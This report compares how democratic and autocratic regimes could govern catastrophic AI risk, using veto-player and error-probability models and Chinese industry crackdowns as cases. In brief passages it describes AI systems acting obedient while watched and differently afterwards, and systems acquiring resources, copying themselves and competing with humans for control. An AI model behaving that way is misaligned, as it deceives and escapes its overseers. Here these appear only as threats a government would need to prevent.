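# Which Regime Types Are Better Placed to Govern Catastrophic AI Risk

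## The question and the terms it needs

A country's regime type is the set of rules by which its rulers gain, use and lose power. Political scientists have long compared how different regimes cope with wars, epidemics and industrial accidents. Many researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. To prevent that, a government might have to restrain a profitable and militarily useful industry before any disaster happens. People who study the problem disagree about whether an authoritarian state or a democracy is more likely to succeed.

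One argument for centralized states is that a ruling party that stands above the courts and the legislature can order a laboratory to close and expect compliance, without waiting for a vote or a lawsuit. The rival argument is that open societies are more likely to learn that a technology is dangerous, because scientists can publish alarming results, employees can go to the press, and opposition politicians gain by exposing what the government has missed.

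Both claims could be true, since one concerns acting on a danger and the other concerns detecting it. A government with unlimited power to stop a danger will not do so if it never learns of it, and a country where everyone knows about the danger may still argue over it for too long. The dispute is about which failure is more likely and more harmful, and a simple probability model can quantify that trade-off. Both claims also assume that the government wants to prevent the catastrophe, which may be false.

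### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI systems, or people using them, cause mass death, societal collapse or a permanent loss of human control. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) trace it to four sources: malicious use, competitive racing, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AI systems. They reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, including extinction and permanent dystopia.

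Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate misuse with a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing non-toxic drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Accidents can happen without the developer intending harm, for example if it leaks a dangerous model, loses it to thieves, or has managers who suppress staff concerns. The paper's precedents are Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle. The first was a Soviet disaster and the other two were American, so both kinds of regime have had serious accidents.

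Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. A system might pursue a badly specified goal to an extreme, or appear obedient while its operators are watching and behave differently afterwards. Racing makes every other kind of failure more likely, because companies and armies that fear falling behind deploy systems they would otherwise hold back.

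Another risk is that a small group seizes power and uses AI for surveillance and censorship until nobody can remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as malicious use. A comparison of regimes needs to treat it separately, because the government expected to prevent the other harms may itself cause this one.

### How frontier AI differs from earlier hazards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies make them. In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Having so few companies to inspect ought to make oversight easier for any government.

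The speed of change, by contrast, makes slow deliberation a greater disadvantage for AI than for bridges or food additives. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, a law that takes two years to pass comes into force when there is roughly eleven times as much AI computing power as when it was drafted.

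Much of the relevant knowledge is also private. In the first decades of nuclear weapons, governments ran the laboratories and employed the people who understood the danger. With frontier AI, a company may know what its newest model can do months before any official does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed. Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's inner workings, and they may not know that an unreleased model exists. They therefore depend heavily on what insiders are willing and able to tell them.

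Finally, some of the harm may be impossible to undo. A regulator can shut a reactor or recall a drug, but it cannot recall an "open-weight" model, one whose numerical parameters anybody may download, copy and modify. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* quotes AISI's description of the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", though AISI also sees benefits in open models, such as privacy and lower cost. An engineered pathogen would be worse still. Irreversible harm weakens a common defence of democracy, that it corrects its mistakes.

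### Regime types and their measurement

A liberal democracy has competitive elections, independent courts, a free press and legal limits on the executive. An autocracy is a regime whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections. Using these definitions to compare countries requires first classifying each country.

The best-known attempt is the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg. It draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts, who rate hundreds of attributes of each political system. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two components. The electoral component covers the quality of elections along with freedom of expression, the media and association. The liberal component covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

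V-Dem researchers also sort countries into four groups. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but without enough freedom to make them fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, and a liberal democracy adds effective constraints on the executive and equality before the law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, 31 of them liberal, and 92 autocracies, 35 of them closed. Measurement error makes the borders between groups uncertain, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

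Countries can also change regime type. According to V-Dem figures reported by Pew Research Center, the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. Nord and colleagues now class it as an electoral democracy, though it is close enough to the threshold that it might still be a liberal one. The score fell mostly because checks on the president weakened, especially those from Congress, while the electoral components held steady. The American system of 2026 may therefore decide and err differently from the one political scientists described ten years ago.

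An index of this kind measures how democratic a country is, but gives little information about how an autocracy makes decisions. The standard source for that is the data set from Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014). *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* classifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, based on who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. The party has this control in a dominant-party regime, the officer corps as an institution in a military regime, and the royal family in a monarchy. In a personalist regime, a narrow circle around one man has control, and he may be a soldier or a civilian.

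Classifying regimes takes some care, as the difference between a military regime and a military strongman shows. A rival data set counts a regime as military if the ruler has ever served in the military. That rule is easy to apply, but it groups a general who answers to a junta with a general who has had his rivals shot. Geddes and colleagues instead had coders answer factual questions, such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has killed or jailed fellow officers. They found that military and personalist dictatorships receive similar scores on Polity, a widely used democracy scale, so the score alone does not show which of the two a regime is.

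Two broader terms follow from this work. In an institutionalized autocracy, a party, junta or other elite body can constrain or replace the leader. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces without effective constraint from other elites. The difference is one of degree, and a regime can shift from one to the other without a coup or constitutional change. The same researchers later gathered data on traits that change during a regime's life, and the project page of the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* lists a separate measure of personalism. Personalism matters for AI because personalist leaders may take risks that a party committee would refuse. The 2014 classification stops in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping became China's leader, so it cannot show which kind of autocracy China is now.

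### State capacity and the will to act

Regime type is easy to confuse with state capacity, a government's ability to gather information, raise revenue and carry out its decisions. V-Dem classes China, Haiti and Somalia as closed autocracies, but only China has the officials and police to close a large technology company by order. It classes Germany and the Seychelles as liberal democracies, but Germany would probably have many more AI inspectors. When an autocracy handles a crisis well, its autocratic rules may have helped, or it may have had a competent civil service that would have done as well under an elected government.

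The will to act is separate from the ability to act. A government may have the legal power and the staff to suspend the training of a dangerous model, but decline to do so because it counts on AI for economic growth or military advantage. From outside, this looks the same as being unable to act. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer will from ability. A state that crushes an industry for political reasons has shown that it can stop an industry, but this is weak evidence that it would stop dangerous AI development for the sake of safety.

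### Six tasks

Preventing a catastrophe involves several tasks, and a regime may be good at some and bad at others. Suppose testers at an AI company find that a new model can effectively help someone make a pathogen.

Someone first has to *notice* the danger, which requires people with the skill to look for it and the freedom to look where the answer may be unwelcome. They then have to *pass on* the news to those who can act on it. The news may have to get past managers who want to release the model and officials whose careers suffer when they bring bad news to their superiors. Those at the top have to *decide* what to do before the danger spreads. They might halt the work, pause it, or redirect its money and talent. The government must then *enforce* the decision against the company, its competitors and sometimes its own local authorities, which may want the tax revenue.

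The government may still decide wrongly, either by failing to restrict something dangerous (a missed danger) or by restricting something safe (a false alarm). To *correct* either mistake, someone must be able to discover it and say so, and the people who made it must either change the decision or lose office. Finally, governments may have to *keep agreements* with one another, because a rival country may be building the same kind of model. Each will want some reason to believe that the others will comply.

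Dividing the work into separate tasks avoids a problem with studies that use a single democracy score. A free press probably helps a country notice dangers, while a strong legislature may slow its decisions. Both raise the score, so a study that finds no overall effect of democracy may have missed two large effects that cancel out. Averaging a regime's performance across the tasks would also be misleading, because excellent enforcement doesn't help if the warning never leaves the laboratory.

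### Where the frontier developers are

In late 2026 the leading frontier companies are American, with Chinese companies some months behind. The gap is much wider in hardware than in models. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and faces export controls. It also has only three of the sixty largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

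How far Chinese models trail the best American ones depends on the test and the date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which matched a score an American closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi ranked second on another index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic. Chinese models lag further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, and AISI found a gap of four to seven months for two other Chinese models.

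These figures all compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller. If the gap is close to these estimates, China would catch up within months if the United States alone halted development, which is one reason the list of tasks includes keeping agreements.

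The United States and China are poor stand-ins for democracy and autocracy in general. V-Dem currently classifies neither as a liberal democracy. They differ in wealth, legal tradition, industrial structure and access to chips as well as in regime, and any of these could explain a difference in how they govern AI. If Chinese developers had fewer serious accidents, for instance, the reason might be the Communist Party's authority over them, or only that they had less computing power. A claim about regime types needs evidence from many regimes facing a similar danger. That evidence hardly exists yet for frontier AI, and the nearest substitutes come from older hazards, such as epidemics and nuclear technology, that dozens of governments have had to handle.

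## Speed, vetoes and errors in centralized and divided government

The claim that autocracies can act faster on AI rests mostly on how few people in them can block a decision. An American bill, by contrast, needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes it. *The 30-Day problem*, a 2026 blog post by a student, Enow, describes a Chinese government that could choose a new model for its surveillance system on Monday and have it working across the country by Friday. That government could deploy a dangerous model just as quickly, so speed makes a country safer only when the decision is right.

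Vetoes slow a government down, which political scientists have studied at length. They also change the mistakes it makes, which economists have modelled.

### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the idea to compare systems that scholars had usually classified separately, such as presidential and parliamentary ones. He argued that policy change gets harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when the members of each collective veto player are more united.

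A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to current law. Suppose that the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a full ban), that current law is at 2, and that each player wants the law as close as possible to their own ideal. A player whose ideal is 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6, and a player at 8 will accept anything above 2, so they can agree on any rule between 2 and 6. Adding a third player at 5 makes no difference, because that player would accept everything the other two can agree on. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it explains why a president from the majority party may add little delay. But a player at 1 would accept only weaker rules, which the others would reject, so the law would stay at 2 even if all the others wanted it stricter.

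Some evidence supports the theory. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, found that parliamentary democracies with more veto players passed more laws on working time and working conditions overall, but fewer significant ones. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes a before-and-after case from the European Union. Until the Single European Act took effect in 1987, member governments normally decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. After they moved to qualified majorities, they adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

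The number of veto players is a poor guide to regime type. By Tsebelis's count, Britain and Greece have one each, because a single party usually controls the government and parliament, while the United States and Italy have several. An institutionalized autocracy may also have more than one, if each member of a junta can block a decision. Stalled AI bills in the US Congress are therefore evidence about only one kind of democracy. A British government with a secure majority could probably legislate much faster. Even the US government may be able to do more than its number of veto players implies, since Tsebelis expects judges and officials to become more independent where legislators are deadlocked.

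### Approval by all and approval by any

Tsebelis's players disagree because they want different things, but governments can also go wrong when everyone shares the same goals, because nobody knows for certain which dangers are real. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modelled how an organization's structure combines its members' honest mistakes.

In their model, members judge projects that may be good or bad. In a "hierarchy" every member must approve a project, and in a "polyarchy" any one member can go ahead alone. If each of *n* members independently approves with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves with probability *p*ⁿ and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Despite the name, a government with many vetoes is a hierarchy in this sense, because a bill must get past every body that holds a veto. An all-powerful ruler is a single judge, so *n* =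 1.

Suppose a restriction on AI needs the approval of four bodies, perhaps two legislative chambers, a president and a constitutional court. Each body approves a justified restriction with probability 0.7 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3. The probability that all four approve is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, for the justified restriction and 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, for the unjustified one. A single central authority with the same judgment would pass them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The table adds two other decision rules for comparison.

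| Who must agree | Justified restriction passes | Unjustified restriction passes |
|---|---|---|
| One centre | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All of four bodies | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| Any one of four bodies | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Any three of five bodies | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The government with four vetoes almost never imposes a needless restriction, but it blocks about three-quarters of the necessary ones. The single centre misses far fewer dangers but imposes many more needless restrictions. Neither is the best arrangement. A majority vote among five bodies makes both errors less often than the single centre, even though none of the five has better judgment than the centre. Divided government therefore misses dangers because each decision-maker has a veto, not because there are many of them. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly finds that, in organizations generally, pure hierarchies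 and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

A rejected bill can be reintroduced, so some missed dangers are only addressed late. If the four bodies made a fresh judgement each year, a justified restriction would take about four attempts on average to pass, compared with one or two under a single centre. Three years between the first and fourth attempts is a long delay when AI computing power is growing so fast, and the real delay could easily be longer because many of the same people would be voting again.

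All of this assumes that developers can act freely until the government stops them. Under a licensing law, they need permission first, and vetoes have the opposite effect. If all four bodies had to approve a new model, and each independently mistook a dangerous model for a safe one with probability 0.3, a dangerous model would be approved with probability of about 0.008. Vetoes also make existing law harder to change, so a divided government may take years to adopt a good restriction but will also struggle to repeal it, whereas a ruler who can impose a ban alone can lift it just as quickly.

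### Laboratories that can each act alone

Without a licensing law, each developer decides whether to release its own models. Suppose five laboratories have each built a similar dangerous model, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of misjudging its model as safe and releasing it. The probability that at least one model is released is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even among people who care only about the common good, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. They can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before acting as their number grows, but commercial laboratories in a race have reason to accept weaker evidence as competitors multiply.

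A government can reduce the risk by requiring an inspector to approve each release as well. If the inspector misses a dangerous model with probability 0.1, independently of the laboratory, the overall risk falls from 0.41 to 0.05. Either kind of regime could do this, but only for laboratories within its reach. If two of the five were abroad and uninspected, those two alone would create a risk of 0.19.

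Acting alone can be beneficial. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and it defends people who go ahead without society's consent. The same arithmetic applies to warnings. If five employees know about a danger and each independently has a 0.2 probability of speaking out, the probability that the public hears of it is 0.67. A country that lets people act alone therefore gets more warnings as well as more reckless releases.

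### From warning to action

One can estimate how often a state prevents a harm by multiplying the probabilities that it notices the danger, passes on the news and then acts on it. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from data.

Suppose that a closed state notices a danger with probability 0.5, passes on the news with probability 0.4 and acts with probability 0.9. It prevents the harm with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. An open state might notice with probability 0.8, pass on the news with probability 0.9 and act with probability 0.3, which gives 0.22. The closed state is weakest at passing on the news and the open state at acting, but their results are nearly the same. The small gap means little, since lowering the open state's probability of acting to 0.25 would close it.

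The exercise is more useful for showing which reforms would help most. Raising the closed state's chance of passing on the news from 0.4 to 0.8 brings its total to 0.36. The open state reaches the same total if its chance of acting rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Each state would gain much less from improving what it already does well. Perfect enforcement would bring the closed state to only 0.20, and perfect noticing and reporting would bring the open state to 0.30.

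Repairs of this kind may be harder than the multiplication implies, because the links can depend on each other. Officials may distort their reports because they fear the same punishments that make orders effective. A closed state that doubled its chance of honest reporting by giving up half its power to enforce would be back at 0.18. An open state has a similar problem if it speeds up action by weakening the courts and legislators who help expose dangers. To avoid this, Enow suggests that elected representatives set limits in advance and delegate quick decisions within them to a standing expert body, subject to audit. In the model, this replaces four approvals with one when time is short, but it also brings back the single centre's false alarms unless the audit catches them.

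### Shared errors and strategic votes

The formulas assume that each body judges independently, which is rarely quite true. Four bodies that all rely on the same expert report behave like one body. If they relied on the same report half the time and judged independently otherwise, a justified restriction would pass with probability 0.47 and an unjustified one with probability 0.15. Shared judgment makes divided government faster but weakens the protection that its divisions provide. James Madison recognized this in the eighteenth century when he argued, in a passage that Tsebelis quotes, that two legislative chambers are less likely to combine for a bad purpose the more they differ.

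Shared judgment lowers the chance that any of the five laboratories releases the dangerous model. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, that chance would fall from 0.41 to 0.1, but they would all release the model at the same time if the test failed.

Agreement may also be insincere. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that a unanimous verdict is hard to trust when the judges may have been captured, because an honest court and a captured one look alike. The same problem would affect a party committee whose members are afraid to contradict the leader. Their votes would add almost nothing to the leader's own judgment.

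People also vote differently when they know that others are voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict, which itself suggests guilt. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, and in their model unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this with groups of three and six. Many participants did vote to convict against their own information, though the theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts. In the same way, a legislator who expects a court to check an AI bill may examine it less carefully. Sah and Stiglitz also find that members of a hierarchy apply looser standards because someone else will review their decisions. Real vetoes may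 thus block fewer good restrictions than 0.7⁴ implies, and let through more bad ones.

### Unequal competence

Giving the single centre a 0.7 chance of being right also hides how much leaders vary. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) compares a society to a fortune run by investment managers. Good and bad choices partly cancel out when the fortune is divided among many managers, but everything depends on one person when there is a single manager. Centralized societies should therefore have more extreme results, even if their average is no worse. Sah's examples are Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and Uganda under Idi Amin.

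Suppose a country is equally likely to get a ruler who recognizes real dangers with probability 0.9 or one who does so with probability 0.5. The average is 0.7. But compared with a fixed probability of 0.7, the chance of missing three dangers in a row more than doubles, from 0.027 to 0.063, because a poor ruler would be in charge for all three. The chance of catching all three also rises, from 0.34 to 0.43.

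Economic data fit this prediction. *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (Almeida and Ferreira 2002) found that both the best and the worst growth records are more likely to belong to autocracies. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) calculated average annual growth for each decade from data going back to 1789. The standard deviation was 3.2 percentage points among autocracies and 2.1 among democracies. The difference shrinks when Knutsen compares countries only with their own past, so some of it probably reflects other features of the countries. Leaders do seem to matter, though. Jones and Olken, cited by Knutsen, found that growth changes after autocrats die of natural causes in office but not after democratic leaders do. Economic growth is very different from AI safety, but both depend on leaders' judgment.

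### When only one of the errors is permanent

Whether a country should prefer one centre or four vetoes depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, a government that moves from four vetoes to one centre adopts an extra 46% of justified restrictions and an extra 29% of unjustified ones. If one proposed restriction in ten is justified, the move is worthwhile when a missed danger does at least about six times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one in a hundred is justified, a missed danger has to do about 63 times as much harm. A mistaken pause on a new model delays its benefits, but a government can lift the pause. Because it cannot undo an engineered pandemic, missing the worst AI risks could do far more than 63 times as much harm as a false alarm.

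That does not settle the matter in favour of one centre, because a country can also change how many approvals a restriction needs. Sah shows how to find the best number, which is the smallest at which the votes give enough reason to expect a restriction to do more good than harm. With five bodies of the same quality as before, and one proposal in ten justified, four should have to agree if the two errors are equally harmful. If a missed danger is a hundred times as harmful as a needless restriction, two are enough. If it is a thousand times as harmful, the country should restrict even if all five object, because their judgment is not reliable enough to justify the risk of missing a danger.

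Few people would accept that last result as a general policy, since it would ban almost anything that someone could describe as catastrophic. It also assumes that false alarms do little harm, which is wrong if a restriction stays in force after the reasons for it are gone. In a country with many veto players, one mistaken ban could last for decades. A government could limit this harm by letting any one of several bodies order a short pause that would lapse unless a majority voted to extend it.

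## How China can halt or redirect a technology sector, and where its power stops

Among countries with frontier AI developers, China comes closest to having a central authority that can impose restrictions on its own. Between 2020 and 2022, its government stopped what would then have been the largest share sale in history, closed most of the country's tutoring companies and outlawed Bitcoin mining, an industry in which China led the world. None of this needed a vote in the national legislature. However, some of the banned business soon resumed in secret, and the government later reversed some of its restrictions.

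### The levers

The Communist Party can redirect an industry before anyone writes a rule. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, one of the Party's top bodies, that China should mobilize resources nationwide for AI and put practical applications first. A speech like this creates no penalties, but ministries turn it into plans, local governments offer money to projects that fit it, and officials know their promotion depends partly on carrying it out.

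Companies also need permission for particular products. A publisher cannot charge for a video game in China, for example, until the game has an approval number. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has required companies to register any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion and explain how it works. CAC later extended this register to chatbots. Filing works much like a licence, because a company that launches a chatbot before CAC accepts its filing risks losing the product, although formally a filing only informs the regulator.

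Before filing, the company carries out a security assessment. Under technical requirements from February 2024, chatbot developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. Most of the 31 risks on the accompanying list concern a model's possible output, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates or infringes somebody's rights. CAC can also open a cybersecurity review of a company that holds a lot of personal data and stop it from taking new customers during the review.

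Shareholdings give the state influence inside companies. In April 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which gave it the right to appoint a director. Credit is a blunter tool. The state owns the largest banks, and in August 2020 regulators set debt limits that cut off the most indebted property developers from new loans. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted sixteen months later. The state can also steer money towards an industry. Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US Congress, described a $138 billion national venture capital fund that has robotics among its main targets. It is harder to cut off funding to AI companies with rich owners. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

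The Party chooses the heads of state-owned companies and regulators, and many private companies have Party committees. Investigators can detain executives or bar them from leaving the country. In February 2023 the technology banker Bao Fan disappeared, and his company later said he was cooperating with an investigation. A few such cases can make a whole industry cautious.

Finally, the government runs enforcement campaigns, in which many agencies concentrate on one target for a few months. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Campaigns overcome agencies' usual reluctance to work together, but old habits can return when officials move on to another target.

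### Platforms

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with banks. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing.

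China stopped the sale ten days after the speech, but took almost three years to settle what Ant could do instead. Regulators made the company restructure its lending, Ma gave up control in January 2023, and the central bank and other regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) that July. Regulators had worried about Ant's lending before the speech, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly they would understand a new danger.

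The government acted against Didi, a ride-hailing company, only after it had listed in New York. Regulators had reportedly urged Didi to delay the listing, but it went ahead on 30 June 2021. Two days later CAC opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. Existing customers could still book rides. CAC fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022 and let it register new users again in January 2023. Didi's revenue fell by about 19% in 2022, though COVID-19 lockdowns probably explain some of that.

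The games regulator simply stopped approving new games from late July 2021 until April 2022. During the freeze, it also limited players under 18 to three hours in an ordinary week. Domestic game sales fell by about 10% in 2022. Children may not have obeyed the limit, because they could borrow an adult's account. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examined more than seven billion hours of play around an earlier limit, set in 2019, and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a fall among children alone.

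The crackdown helped push Alibaba's shares down about 80% by October 2022 from their peak two years earlier, although a weak economy and the threat of expulsion from American exchanges also hurt them. In March 2022 the government promised to finish its "rectification" of the platforms soon, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a public meeting with business leaders. The government reversed a smaller measure much faster. In December 2023 the games regulator proposed limits on spending inside games, and Tencent and NetEase, the largest Chinese games companies, lost about $80 billion in market value in one day. Within weeks the official responsible had lost his post and the draft had vanished from the regulator's website. The fall in share prices had much the same effect as a veto, although investors had no formal power to block the rules.

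### Tutoring

On 24 July 2021 the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, published an order that banned companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education. Existing companies had to become non-profit organizations. They could not raise money on the stock market or teach these subjects at weekends or in the holidays, when most of their customers were free. The leadership wanted to reduce pressure on pupils and costs for parents.

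The Ministry of Education reported that by February 2022 the number of tutoring centres for these subjects had fallen from about 124,000 to under 10,000, and the number of online providers from 263 to 34. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people in 2021 and lost about 90% of its market value.

These figures cover only registered businesses. Demand for tutoring continued because students still faced competitive entrance exams. Teachers gave lessons in private flats, and some families hired tutors under the title of housekeeper, a practice the ministry specifically forbade. Detailed rules on penalties came into force only in October 2023, more than two years after the ban. New Oriental moved into subjects the ban didn't cover, courses for older students, and online shopping. By the year to May 2024, its revenue had returned to its pre-ban level. The government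 closed a line of business across the country within months, but many of the people and companies in it found other ways to serve the same families.

An AI ban would leave a similar demand in place, since companies would still want the best model they could get. Engineers who lost their jobs when a laboratory was shut down could take what they knew to another company or country.

### Bitcoin mining

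Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to add transactions to a shared record, and they earn new coins when they win. Of the three cases, their warehouses of power-hungry chips most resemble AI data centres. On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on mining. Provinces then issued their own orders, and Sichuan told power companies in June to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. In September the national planning agency and other bodies banned new mines and ordered the gradual closure of existing ones.

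The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used miners' internet addresses to estimate their locations. It put China's share of Bitcoin's computing power at 44% in May 2021 and zero in July, while the worldwide total fell by roughly half. But in September its estimate for China rose to 22%. Miners could hardly have rebuilt so much in a month, and the centre thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had used foreign connections to hide their location until they felt safer. The estimate of zero was therefore probably wrong, and a government relying on the same data would have concluded that it had stopped all mining.

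Other miners shipped their machines abroad. The US share of the network rose from 17% in April 2021 to 35% in August, and the worldwide total had recovered by the end of the year, so China had cut mining on its own territory without reducing it much globally. Covert mining also continued in China. Hashrate Index, an industry data service, put the country's share at about 14% in October 2025, four years after the ban. Provinces with spare electricity and half-empty data centres still had reason to tolerate it.

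Large-scale AI training would be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines can work separately, so an owner can divide them among many small sites. Chips that train a frontier model normally exchange data constantly over very fast connections, which favours putting thousands of them in a few large buildings. Running a finished model is easier to disperse, because each copy needs far fewer chips. China could probably stop its largest training runs more completely than it stopped mining, but it would have more trouble stopping people from using existing models.

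### Why orders weaken on the way down

*Policy Making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) described the Chinese system as fragmented below its top leaders, and scholars now call this "fragmented authoritarianism". A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can order the other to act. A ministry's local office answers both to the ministry and to the local government, which often controls its budget and staff. When these bodies disagree, they bargain, delay or ask a leader to decide. China may therefore have one veto player on questions its top leaders care about, and many bodies that can obstruct policy on other questions.

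Local officials in China can hide activity they are supposed to report. Between 2017 and 2021, Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a cryptocurrency-mining company money and electricity. At one point the company used about a tenth of the city's power, while officials disguised the consumption in their reports. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, but the Party could punish him only once it knew about the mine, which local officials had by then helped for several years.

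AI divides the bureaucracy along similar lines. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, places the Ministry of State Security and CAC on the side of control. It places the national planning agency and the industry ministry, which have to spread AI through the economy, on the side of speed. Lee warns that this division is imperfect. The industry ministry, for instance, helped write the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and all four bodies answer to the same Party leadership.

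Local governments have their own reasons to prefer fast AI development. They use funding and cheap rent to compete for AI companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A city that has spent heavily on an AI company would lose money and jobs if Beijing closed the company. That city might also be the first to learn that the company was breaking a rule.

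### Binding AI rules and guidance

Most of what China has written about catastrophic AI risk is non-binding guidance, and its binding rules mostly cover services available to the public.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules | March 2022 | Binding | Registration and users' rights |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Binding | Public chatbots and image generators |
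| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Marking AI-generated content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Risks of all kinds, including loss of control |
| AI agent guidelines | May 2026 | Guidance | Systems that carry out tasks themselves |
| General AI law | Not adopted | None | Under study |

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. Developers must prevent illegal output, uphold "core socialist values" and use lawfully obtained training data. If a service could sway public opinion, the developer must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But the measures exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they give CAC no power to approve a training run, however large, or to inspect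 a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

The governance frameworks cover those dangers more directly. CAC oversaw all three editions. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the 2024 edition already acknowledged that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on CAC's website linked that principle to human survival.

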